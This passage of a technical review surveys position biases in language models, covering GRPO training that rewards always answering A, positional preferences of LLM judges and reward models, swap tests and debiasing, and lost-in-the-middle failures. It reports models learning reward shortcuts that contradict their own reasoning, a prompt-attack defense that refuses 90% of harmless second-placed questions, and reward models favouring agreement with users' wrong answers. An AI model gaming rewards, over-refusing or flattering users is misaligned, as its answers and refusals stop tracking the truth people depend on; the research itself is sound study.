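where $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model is guessing, and two of its eight sampled answers are A. If A is right, each of those two gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the other six about −0.6. With shuffled answers, the rewarded letter changes from question to question and these pushes largely cancel. In always-A training, they all favour the same letter.

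The underlying weakness, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), is that a lucky guess can earn as much credit as a reasoned answer. This problem is worst in tasks with few possible answers, because guesses succeed more often.

Once all eight sampled answers are A, they all earn the same reward for correctness and their advantages are zero. A model that enters the last stage in this state learns nothing more from that reward, so it can keep reasoning well while giving an answer that ignores the reasoning. That would explain the juice-box example, and it might also explain why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut. If a model can pick the right option without writing out any reasoning, its eight answers are all correct from the start, so their advantages are also zero and the reward doesn't train the model to choose A.

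This account is conjecture, but training models on the last stage alone would test it. If models that always reason first still learned to answer A, the earlier stages could not be the cause.

### Weaker confounds and other positions

Mishra and colleagues tested only a perfect confound and note that weaker ones may behave differently. There is a simple theoretical reason to expect this. Let $b_i$ be the share of training questions whose right answer is at position $i$, and let $c_i$ be the log-probability of the content if option $i$ is right. By Bayes' rule, the best possible predictor scores option $i$ as

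$$z_i = c_i + \log b_i$$

If 40% of the right answers are at B and 20% at each other letter, the ideal bonus for B is $\log 2$, or about 0.7 logits. A bonus of that size changes the answer only when the content leaves B nearly tied with the best option. As the share at B approaches 100%, the bonus grows without limit and the content stops mattering. So the same kind of training can produce either a weak preference for B or a rule of always choosing it, depending on how rarely the right answer is elsewhere.

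In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weakened the confound, though their cue was text instead of a position. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for running code. Only the factual questions included an instruction about how to format the answer. After training, the model searched the web on 23.4% of new maths problems with the instruction and on 1.7% without it.

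In other runs, the researchers attached the instruction to some of the maths problems too. When 80% of the questions with the instruction were factual, the difference fell to 11.7 points, and at 70% it was zero. There may be a threshold between these levels, but each was tested with only one training run.

In CoinRun, by comparison, exceptions in just 2% of the levels had a clear effect. This is probably because an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, whereas a model that makes a needless web search can often ignore the results and still solve the problem. A model that answers A when A is wrong also gets no reward, so exceptions should work better against a positional shortcut than they did against needless searches.

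In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with another perfect cue by numbering each maths question with its own answer. The model learned to use the number and failed when the researchers removed it or made it misleading. They also estimated how far the model had settled on a final answer after each step of its written reasoning, and found that it tended to settle earlier when it relied on the cue. The same measurement on the always-A models would show whether they had settled on A before the first line of arithmetic.

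The evidence on context position is older. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions by marking words in a passage. In every training example, the answer was in the first sentence. On a 0–100 measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the model scored 85.8 on new questions whose answers were also in the first sentence and 12.1 on questions whose answers came later. BERT marked its answers in the passage instead of choosing among lettered options, so a preference for a particular letter cannot explain the result.

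BERT learned to prefer the start of a passage only when the training passages also had later sentences that never contained the answer. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage down to its first sentence, which contained the answer, the model scored 81.2 on ordinary passages, not far below the 85.1 of a model trained on an equally large random sample.

Their remedy uses the Bayes formula in reverse. During training, they added a fixed bonus for the first sentence to the model's scores, so that the model would learn less of a preference for that sentence, and they removed the bonus before testing. A bonus of 1 logit raised the score on answers in later sentences only from 12.1 to 18.7. When the network could adjust the size of the bonus, the bonus averaged 7.4 during training, and the score on those answers rose to 79.8. If the answer is always in the first sentence during training,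 the bonus has to be very large, so it makes sense that 1 logit was too little.

### Which of two equally good cues does a model learn?

In always-A training, content and position both predict the reward perfectly, so something else must determine which of them a model learns. One approach is to rate each cue's strength, much as chess players are rated. Suppose all the code in a training set comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English. A classifier trained to tell code from prose could learn to recognize Spanish instead. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code would show which cue it had learned, and the size of its preference would estimate the difference in strength between the two cues. If the ratings are meaningful, they should also predict the results for untested pairs of cues.

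Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, ran a contest of this kind with BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. Three shortcuts worked on every training question:

- look in the first sentence;
- look in the sentence that shares the longest phrase with the question;
- pick the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date.

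Both models were then tested on questions where only one shortcut worked. They did best when that shortcut was choosing the first sentence, even early in training. But they also did better when only one of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. Similarly, the cheese and the corner both influenced where the maze-solving mouse went.

Shinoda and colleagues also varied the share of exceptions in the training data. BERT did equally well on both kinds of question when 70% of the training answers were outside the first sentence. For two shortcuts in multiple-choice questions, the corresponding share of exceptions was 80% for a telltale word in the correct option and 90% for word overlap between that option and the passage. They conclude that the easier a shortcut is to learn, the fewer exceptions it takes to counter it.

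Ko and colleagues found that about 68% of the answers in the full training collection are outside the first sentence. Equal performance at 70% may therefore only mean that the model does equally well on both kinds of answer when the training data has roughly its normal mix.

These results make it unsurprising that so many of the always-A models chose by position rather than arithmetic, since choosing A requires no calculation. But a cue's strength must also depend on the model. The larger Qwen models chose by arithmetic, presumably because they were already good at it. Yang and colleagues found that a cue's meaning matters too. Tags that suggest looking something up increased needless searches by up to 39.2 points, while tags that suggest code, attached to the same factual questions, increased them by at most 3.5.

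### Examples, written questions and other models

A pattern in the prompt can make a model prefer A without additional training. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always A. The models of the time then often wrote reasoning that argued for A on a new question, without mentioning the pattern. The biases they tested lowered accuracy by up to 36%. The bias that worked examples added in Qwen3-1.7B may be an accidental case of the same effect.

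In Turpin's experiment, the model's reasoning supported the answer A, probably because the examples in the prompt influenced the model while it was reasoning. In the juice-box example, the reasoning contradicted the answer A. The reward there had trained the model to give a particular letter as its final answer, whether or not its reasoning supported that letter.

Questions written by language models could also introduce accidental imbalances into training data. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had 15 models write multiple-choice questions about school subjects, news articles or images. Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models used D too rarely. Training on such questions would be a weak version of always-A training, but by the Bayes formula a moderate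 imbalance should produce only a small bonus.

When Tang and colleagues removed the letters, the right answer moved towards the start of the list, so the letters had been reducing a preference for that position. Asking for a balanced distribution made the answers more even, especially in reasoning models, though smaller models still struggled. Tang and colleagues could also partly predict the right answer's position from a model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written any options. Adding a vector to that state in Llama 3.2 3B moved the right answer from A to B in up to about 22% of cases, so the early state can affect where the answer goes.

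Safety training can also make a model depend on position. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions refused 6% of harmless MMLU questions that came first in a prompt and 90% of those that came second.

A model can also acquire a preference from another model through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's outputs. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* describes how a teacher that prefers owls can pass this preference on even when its outputs are only lists of numbers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a preference for an answer letter can also pass through data that never refers to that preference. The paper reports transfer in seven of eight models, but the size ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points,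 which is negligible in practice, to about 10.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer depended largely on a subset of the training tokens. Excluding those tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within the noise. The transfer was also stronger for some letters than for others, and the relations between the letters' tokens inside the network predicted these differences. This suggests that the student inherits something about the letter itself as well as its slot. Analysis of Phi-3-medium found a controllable internal direction for the preference, even though the preference did not show up in the letters the model chose.

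## Do model judges and reward models favour a position?

In always-A training, an answer key determined which letter earned the reward. Tasks such as summarizing an article have no answer key, so developers often take the reward from another model, either a judge or a reward model that scores each response separately. If a judge tends to pick whichever response comes first, that bias affects the rewards of every model trained on its verdicts.

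Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced the use of language models as judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed well with human preferences overall, but that judges favoured certain positions and long responses. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Lin Shi and colleagues found that sensitivity to order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

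### The swap test

With only two responses, X and Y, the permutation test becomes a swap test. The tester shows the judge X first, then repeats the question with Y first. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen X once and Y once, so its verdict depended on position.

One such result proves little if the judge's answers are partly random. A judge that tossed a coin between two equally good responses would pick the same slot twice in half of all swap tests. But it would pick the first slot twice about as often as the second slot twice, so a large imbalance between these two outcomes indicates a preference for a position.

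In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 1,000 pairs of summaries of news articles. They told the judges to answer A, B or C, where C meant a tie, and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed with the order on 329 pairs. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second in 273 of these pairs and whichever came first in 27. In the other 29, it called a tie in one order only.

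Claude Haiku 4.5 depended far more on order. Its verdict changed on 908 pairs; it chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs, choosing the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38.

### An order term and a quality term

These counts depend on the summaries as well as on the judge, because a judge's preference has more influence when the responses are close. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, separate the two with a logistic model. If $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first response, then

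$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + d$$

Here $d$ is the judge's estimate of how much better the first response is than the second, and $b$ is the order term, which favours the first response when positive and the second when negative. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $d$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, as in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices.

With a judge where $b = 1$, two equally good responses each win 73% of the time when they come first and 27% when they come second. A response with a lead of 4 wins 99% of the time when first and 95% when second. The same order term changes the win rate by 46 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. A developer comparing two versions of one model is closer to the first case, because their responses are often about equally good.

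Zhang and colleagues use a version that allows ties. The first response scores $\theta+\beta$, the second scores $-\theta-\beta$, a tie has a separate score, and a softmax turns the three into probabilities. The log-odds of the first response against the second are then $2\theta + 2\beta$, so their $\beta$ is half of $b$. Their estimate for GPT-4o-mini is $\beta = -0.57$, so the first of two equally good summaries wins 24% of the verdicts that aren't ties. Treating $\beta$ as the whole order term would wrongly give 36%.

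The swap counts allow a check on these estimates. The odds of first against second are $e^{b+d}$ in one order and $e^{b-d}$ in the other. If the two verdicts are independent for a given pair, multiplying the odds gives

$$\frac{P(\text{first both times})}{P(\text{second both times})} = e^{b+d}\,e^{b-d} = e^{2b}$$

The quality difference cancels out, so the ratio of the two counts gives an estimate of $b$ even when it isn't known which summaries were better. The last two columns of the table show how often the first of two equally good summaries would win, excluding ties.

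| Judge | First both times | Second both times | Reported $\beta$ | First wins, from $\beta$ | First wins, from counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | 45% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | 1% | 3% |

The two methods agree closely for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the first summary won twice in only one pair, so the exact size of the order term is uncertain. Large values also call for caution because Zhang and colleagues' method estimated 1.40 for an artificial judge with a true $\beta$ of 2.0, although they describe the recovery as accurate. As probabilities, the estimated and true values are 94% and 98%, a difference that matters little for deciding whether to trust the judge.

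The paper describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position because the range of plausible values for its $\beta$ includes zero. However, a judge with no preference would rarely produce a split as uneven as 68 to 38, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably slightly prefers the second summary.

The first summary always had the letter A, and the second was always the last text in the prompt, so the results can't separate the effects of slot, letter and distance from the end. In Seo's test with opaque codes, a small model kept choosing the first image. This shows that a slot preference doesn't require letters, but that model's preference was the opposite of the one found here.

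### Does GPT-4o-mini prefer the first or the second response?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the opposite preference for GPT-4o-mini. The study used 29 tasks, including writing, coding and reasoning, each with two good responses that were hard to rank. The judge compared each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini favoured response A, which the paper describes as the first response, on 21 of the 29 tasks, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini favoured it on 17, which is compatible with chance.

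However, A also denotes GPT-4o-mini's response, and B denotes GPT-4o's. Yagubyan reports randomizing the order on every trial. If so, A can't mean both the first response and GPT-4o-mini's response.

The results for individual tasks suggest that A means the response GPT-4o-mini wrote. On six tasks, both judges gave the same verdict in all 50 trials, choosing A on five tasks and B on one. If the letters meant slots, both judges would have had to ignore the content of these responses and choose the same slot as each other, with the slot differing between tasks. It is much more likely that they chose the same response wherever it appeared.

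If the order was randomized, that removed most of the effect of position, and the 21 tasks reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's answers. If the order was fixed, the result combines that preference with a preference for the first response. Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge's preference for its own answers may explain part of the result. Either way, 21 out of 29 is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours the first response.

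Order may still explain some of the instability in the study. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts varied on 7 of the 29 tasks, and on one of them half the trials produced a verdict other than the most common one. Yagubyan attributes this to small numerical variations in how the provider runs the model. But a judge that always picks the response in the same position would also split its verdicts about evenly between two responses if their order was random. Recording the order of the responses in each trial would show which explanation is right.

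So the reversal between the two studies may not be real. The SCOPE study gives a better reason to doubt that GPT-4o-mini has a fixed favourite position. In that study, it favoured the first option in lists of four and five options without meaningful content. When given two summaries, it clearly favoured the second. The tasks and prompts differ too much to tell what caused the change, but an order term measured with one prompt can't be assumed to hold for another.

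Anthropic's models look more consistent so far. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second of two summaries, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the last of four options when the question was hidden. Cai and colleagues also include Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five order-sensitive judges they picked for a test. If these models share a preference, it is for the last position rather than a particular letter, since the last position was B in one study and usually D in the other. This preference would need testing in a single model.

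### Position in reward models

A reward model usually scores one response at a time, so it cannot favour a response for coming first or second. But the question may contain a list of options, and the score for the right answer may depend on where that answer is in the list.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five reward models for position bias. Three were recent Skywork models, including one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by how well they tell good responses from bad ones. The others were a recent model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one based on DeBERTa. They moved the right answer through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. In a second format, they wrote the options as running text separated by commas, with the right answer first or last.

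All five models had a statistically significant position bias, with deviations of 2 to 28% between positions. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option, while the newer models each favoured at least one option over the others. Training on carefully selected preference data evidently did not remove the bias.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove it from inside the models. They took the network's final-layer vector $h$ for two contrasting sets of examples, subtracted one set's average from the other's, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $v$ associated with the bias. They then removed the part of each vector along that direction before the model computed its score:

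$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

If the score is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, as it typically is in reward models, the edit changes it by $-(v \cdot h)(w \cdot v)$, so it has no effect on a model whose score doesn't use the direction $v$. The edit also removes any useful information that lies along that direction.

The edit significantly reduced the variation between positions in three of the five models, in both formats. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss because it is well within a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, since it equals the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, but the measured loss is small, at 0.8 points.

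The position bias in the other two models may be spread over several directions, or the examples may not have isolated it. Other biases in the same reward models were harder to remove than position bias, at least where position bias depended mostly on a single direction. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise judge correctly, they still favoured agreeing with the user 24 to 63% of the time. Removing one direction could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

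### When verdicts serve as reward

How a judge's preference for one position affects training depends largely on how the developer orders the responses. If the order is random, each response appears in the favoured position half the time, so the preference favours neither response on average. The preference still makes the verdicts less informative about quality.

Let $p$ be the probability that the first of two equally good responses wins. If one response becomes slightly better, its average win rate over both orders rises by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of $d$. For a judge with no preference, this is one quarter. The ratio between the two is

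$$k = 4p(1-p)$$

and a developer who ignores the order needs about $1/k^2$ times as many comparisons to detect the same small difference. For GPT-4o-mini, with $p = 0.24$, this is nearly twice as many. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it is about 74 times as many if $p$ is 3%, and about 640 times as many if $p$ is 1%. Describing the preference as noise is accurate, but there can be so much of it that the verdicts on close responses are almost useless.

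Position bias distorts a comparison more when the order of the responses is fixed. Suppose a developer compares responses from an old model and a new one, always shows the new model's response second, and uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If the two models are equally good, the new one wins 76% of the verdicts that aren't ties. To win half of them, the old model would have to be good enough to win 76% of an unbiased judge's verdicts.

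A reward model trained on these verdicts would learn to favour whatever distinguishes the new model's responses, such as their tone or formatting. It wouldn't learn to favour the second slot, because it scores each response separately, without information about the order. The training is confounded much as in the always-A experiment, but the judge's preference for a position becomes the reward model's preference for one source. A new judge trained to imitate the verdicts could learn to favour the second slot directly, because its input includes both responses in order.

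The outcome changes again if the model is rewarded during training for beating a fixed opponent. If Claude Haiku 4.5 is the judge and the model's response always comes second, the response will almost always win unless it is much worse than the opponent's. Under GRPO, when every response in a group wins, each has zero advantage, so the model learns little about quality. If its responses always came first, nearly all of them would lose, and the model would again learn little.

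A reward model's preference among listed options could affect training more directly. If it scores answers at D higher, training on its scores could teach a model to choose D when it is unsure. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much models pick up such biases during training, so it is unknown whether a bias of this size would be enough to have this effect.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, which doubles the number of calls. On the 1,000 pairs of summaries, this would leave 858 verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 671 from GPT-4o-mini and 92 from Claude Haiku 4.5, including ties. Under the logistic model, the discarded pairs are mostly close ones, so the remaining verdicts would make the responses look more different than they are.

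Averaging the verdicts from both orders keeps every pair, but Cai and colleagues point out that it doesn't recover the judge's underlying preference. For example, a response with a lead of 2 should have an 88% chance of winning. With Claude Haiku 4.5's order term of −4.7, it would win 6% of the time when shown first and nearly always when shown second, for an average of 53%. Averaging still picks the right winner, but only by a small margin.

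Repeating the question with the responses in the same order and taking a majority vote reduces random variation, but it strengthens any constant preference for one position. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of all 50 trials in 95% of cases. If each verdict independently has a 76% chance of favouring the second of two equally good responses, a majority of 11 verdicts will favour it 97% of the time.

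Estimating the order term makes better use of the verdicts. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, with the responses in both orders. They fitted an order term for each judge and a quality score for each model being judged. When the order term is known, detecting a small difference takes $1/k$ times as many comparisons as with an unbiased judge, instead of $1/k^2$. That is about 1.4 times as many for GPT-4o-mini and between 9 and 25 times as many for Claude Haiku 4.5.

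The method doesn't require every pair in both orders. Suppose the judge sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. Adding the three log-odds gives

$$(s_X - s_Y + b) + (s_Y - s_Z + b) + (s_Z - s_X + b) = 3b$$

where $s$ is each model's quality score. The scores cancel, leaving only the order term. This fails if the judge always sees new models before old ones and never compares two models from the same group. An order term that favours the first slot then looks exactly like higher quality in the new models, and no amount of data can separate them.

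Cai and colleagues tested the method with five order-sensitive judges and swapped only 5% of the comparisons. Pooling the verdicts without regard to order became much worse at predicting human votes, while the fit with order terms remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that followed only position. However, the method assumes that each judge has a single order term, and GPT-4o-mini's behaviour suggests that the term can change with the task. A developer would therefore have to estimate it again for each new prompt. Removing the order term also doesn't make a judge agree with people, so the method uses some human votes as well.

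Using several judges helps only if their position preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues expect opposite preferences to cancel out, and a pair of judges with opposite preferences worked well in their simulations. But all three of their real judges tended to favour the second summary.

Scoring each response separately avoids order effects but gives less precise results. In Yagubyan's study, the average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, depending on the judge, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A developer would need many scores for each response to detect such a small difference.

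Developers can also train the judge itself, for example by rewarding it only when it gives the same verdict in both orders. Cai and colleagues mention several training methods that reduce position bias. But consistency alone is a poor reward, because a judge would also be consistent if it called every pair a tie or always chose the longer response. The reward should also require the right verdict on pairs where people have established which response is better. This requires human labels and access to the judge's weights. The trained judge would also need a swap test on tasks outside the training set, since Mishra and colleagues' smallest Qwen model kept choosing A on other subjects after retraining on shuffled maths questions.

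## Is losing information in the middle of a long text the same kind of shortcut?

When a model judges answers or takes a multiple-choice test, it picks from a short list. In other tasks it has to find one fact in a stack of documents, and it often does worse when the fact is in the middle than when it is near the start or the end. Lower accuracy at a position can have two quite different causes, so this may not be another preference for certain positions, even though it looks like one.

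Suppose a question follows 20 documents and only the tenth contains the answer. A model that fails to read the tenth document will guess, answer from memory or report that it found nothing. A model that prefers the last document will answer from that one, even though it could have used the tenth. The first model has a capability failure and the second is using a positional shortcut, but the difference in accuracy between positions may be the same for both.

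A model may miss information in the middle of a long text because it prefers answers from another position or because it fails to read the middle. If it has a preference, its wrong answers should come from the favoured position. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model that can't find the right passage may also take its answer from another one. A better check is to replace the other documents with text that contains no possible answer. Accuracy should then recover if the cause was a preference, but not if the model fails to read the middle.

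### From a drop of 20 points to 2 or 3

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages and a question that only one of them answered. Accuracy was typically highest when that passage was near the start or end of the list and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20% in the worst case. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest score was below the 56.1% it got without any passages.

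Failure to read the passages can't easily explain that last result, because a model that ignored them could still have answered from memory. The other passages probably did some harm, since they were the closest matches to the question that didn't contain the answer and so offered plausible wrong answers. But the prompt also included an instruction to use only the passages, which may have made the model less likely to answer from memory.

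The second test used up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. The model received one identifier and had to return its partner. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst on pairs in the middle. Stating the identifier both before and after the list made performance nearly perfect. The network reads only forwards, so when the request comes last, it has to process every pair before it receives the identifier to look for. A simple bias toward pairs at the ends should have persisted when the identifier was also stated first, so a failure to read is the better explanation. The same change barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

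Li and colleagues repeated the document test on the eight newer models from their multiple-choice study, with thinking off. They used 20 documents and 500 questions per language, and put the right document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. In English, the position gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3-8B and between 2.1 and 2.8 for the six larger models. The gap was somewhat wider in other languages, averaging 4.0 points in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish.

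With only 500 questions, gaps of 2 or 3 points may be largely noise. But most of the models showed a U-shape, so a small effect probably remains. The test was also easier than the original in one respect, because Li and colleagues chose the other documents at random instead of picking close matches.

The same models generally did best on multiple-choice questions when the right answer came first, but with documents they did well when the relevant information was at either end. A single preference for early positions can't explain both patterns.

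Li and colleagues also looked at 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with thinking on. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and missed the most relevant document in 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the other 22. Only the 18 missed documents look like failures to find the passage. In the 25 cases with conflicting documents, the model seems to have read several passages and chosen badly among them.

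Longer texts don't always produce a U-shape. *HELMET* (2024) placed a fact at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start.

### When the question itself moves

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the question instead of the evidence, putting a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of filler. The filler was either other maths problems with solutions, problems without solutions, or neutral prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the longest texts. The results for neutral prose cover only the five older models.

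| Model | Among solved problems | Among unsolved problems | In neutral prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2 | −34 | – |

Each figure compares two sets of 50 answers, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but the large ones are clear. MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% among solved problems, yet it solved all 50 problems in the middle of neutral prose. It can evidently read a problem that far back, so the other problems must cause most of the loss, which supports a failure to select the right problem. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 30 points even in neutral prose, where there was no other problem to answer, so it seems to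 have trouble reading the middle. The prose test may hide milder reading failures, because a maths problem stands out in a news article.

The wrong answers also suggest that the models answered the wrong problem. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle of the text, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, since many of these answers are small whole numbers.

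Which filler problem the wrong answers matched depended on whether the filler problems were solved. Among solved problems in the shortest texts, all of Qwen's wrong answers matched the last filler problem, whose solution came right before the model's reply. That looks like a preference for the last place, but neither model showed it among unsolved problems. There, 57% of Qwen's wrong answers matched some filler problem but only 5% matched the last one. For MiMo-v2-Flash, the figures were 77% and 3%.

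Models that matched the filler more often also hit the output length limit more often. They may have started working through all the problems in order. Doubling the limit changed accuracy by at most 6 points, but 8,000 tokens hold roughly a hundred short problems, so the doubled limit may still have been too low.

A more basic difficulty with the unsolved problems is that, unless the prompt marks the target very clearly, the model has to guess which problem to answer, and the last one is a sensible guess. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that distraction by similar questions may describe these results better than sensitivity to position. On multiple-choice science questions, unsolved filler lowered the accuracy of three models by 28 to 46 points even when the target was at the end.

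Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of the shortest texts brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy on problems placed at the end. The models could therefore solve the problems, but this result fits both explanations, because a model can answer the copy at the end and ignore the one in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, the second copy fully restored accuracy in only two of the four models tested. The other two fell short by five and six problems out of 50, which could be due to chance.

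Putting the second copy in the middle is more informative. Kimi K2.5 rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, while Qwen stayed at 4%. The filler was unsolved problems for Kimi and MiMo and solved ones for Qwen. Repetition may help a model that is unsure which problem to answer, because it makes one problem stand out. But it also gives the model a second chance to read the problem, so these gains don't rule out a reading failure.

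### Copying the last number

The clearest case of selection by context position is in models' own written reasoning. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three small models on the same kind of maths problem, using prefix completion. A model first solves a problem in writing. The researcher then edits that solution, puts it at the start of the model's reply and adds four hash signs, which mark where the final answer goes. The model only has to write the answer, which isolates this last step from the reasoning before it.

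The table gives the percentage of correct answers on problems that the models originally solved. The rows use slightly different subsets of these problems.

| What the solution contains | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Wrong steps, right answer | 100 | 99.1 | 58.0 |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
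| No solution at all | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Corrupting the numbers in the steps made almost no difference as long as the right answer remained. When Liu replaced the answer with a wrong number and left the steps intact, Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number more than 90% of the time. Qwen did much better with no final number than with a wrong one, so it could finish some of the calculations itself but copied a number when there was one to copy. A failure to read the steps would not produce this difference. Gemma is harder to interpret because it often failed to repeat the answer even from its own unedited solution.

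In another test, Liu left the right answer in place and added a wrong number after it. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time. The wording also mattered. When the text presented the last number as the answer, the two models copied it 89% and 88% of the time. They copied a bare number in the same place only 45% and 26% of the time, and a number introduced as a note 21% and 34% of the time. The rule is closer to "copy the last number that the text presents as the answer" than to "copy the last number".

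"Shortcut" is a slightly harsh word here, because it is natural to repeat the answer announced at the end of a solution, which is normally the result of the reasoning. Liu also found that when the models wrote freely, their final answer matched the last number in their reasoning at least 96% of the time. This isn't separate evidence of a shortcut, because a model that reasoned well and then repeated its conclusion would do the same. The evidence comes from the edited solutions, which show that the small models give the announced number priority over the steps.

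Larger models copied an added wrong number less often. Qwen2.5-7B copied it only 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 4.5% to 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 still copied it 71% of the time.

The copying may have arisen in much the same way as the agent's rule in CoinRun. Worked solutions usually end with their answer, so a model trained to predict such text can do well by copying the last number, just as the agent could do well by going right. This can happen without anyone rewarding final answers, and Liu found the same dependence on the stated answer in base models, which have only learned to predict text. But Liu only edited solutions for models that were already trained. Training a model on solutions that state their answers first, and then repeating the edits, would test this explanation.

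### Counting back from the end

A model can copy the last item in a text without being able to say which item is second from last. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave models short lists of letters or words and asked for the item at a given position. With 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly 83.9% of the time when counting from the start but only 16.1% when counting from the end, even though it could count the items in a list almost perfectly. Even Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time.

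Here the question specifies a position and the model fails to find it, which isn't a positional preference in the usual sense. But the model may fall back on default positions when it fails. When Qwen3.5-4B had to count from the end, it kept returning items from the same few positions, whichever position the question specified.

Counting from the end would be harder for a network that reads forwards. It can immediately record that a letter is seventeenth, but it can't know that the letter is fourth from the end until it has read the rest. A preference for the last option in a list may therefore be easy to implement, because that option is the most recent, but a preference for the second-to-last option would require more work if it depended on counting backwards.

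Reasoning helped larger models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 63% to 94% on a mixture of forward and backward tasks when it could write up to 256 tokens first, while the 2B and 4B models gained little or got worse. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on position questions, its accuracy at picking items from the end of a Python list rose from 17% to 71%. Much of the weakness must therefore come from what the models learned rather than from a hard limit of the architecture.

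Some older models learn a separate code for each position, counted from the start of the text. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) found in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* that such models did noticeably worse when the same sentence began at a later position number. This is a failure to process text at unfamiliar positions and doesn't involve choosing one place over another.

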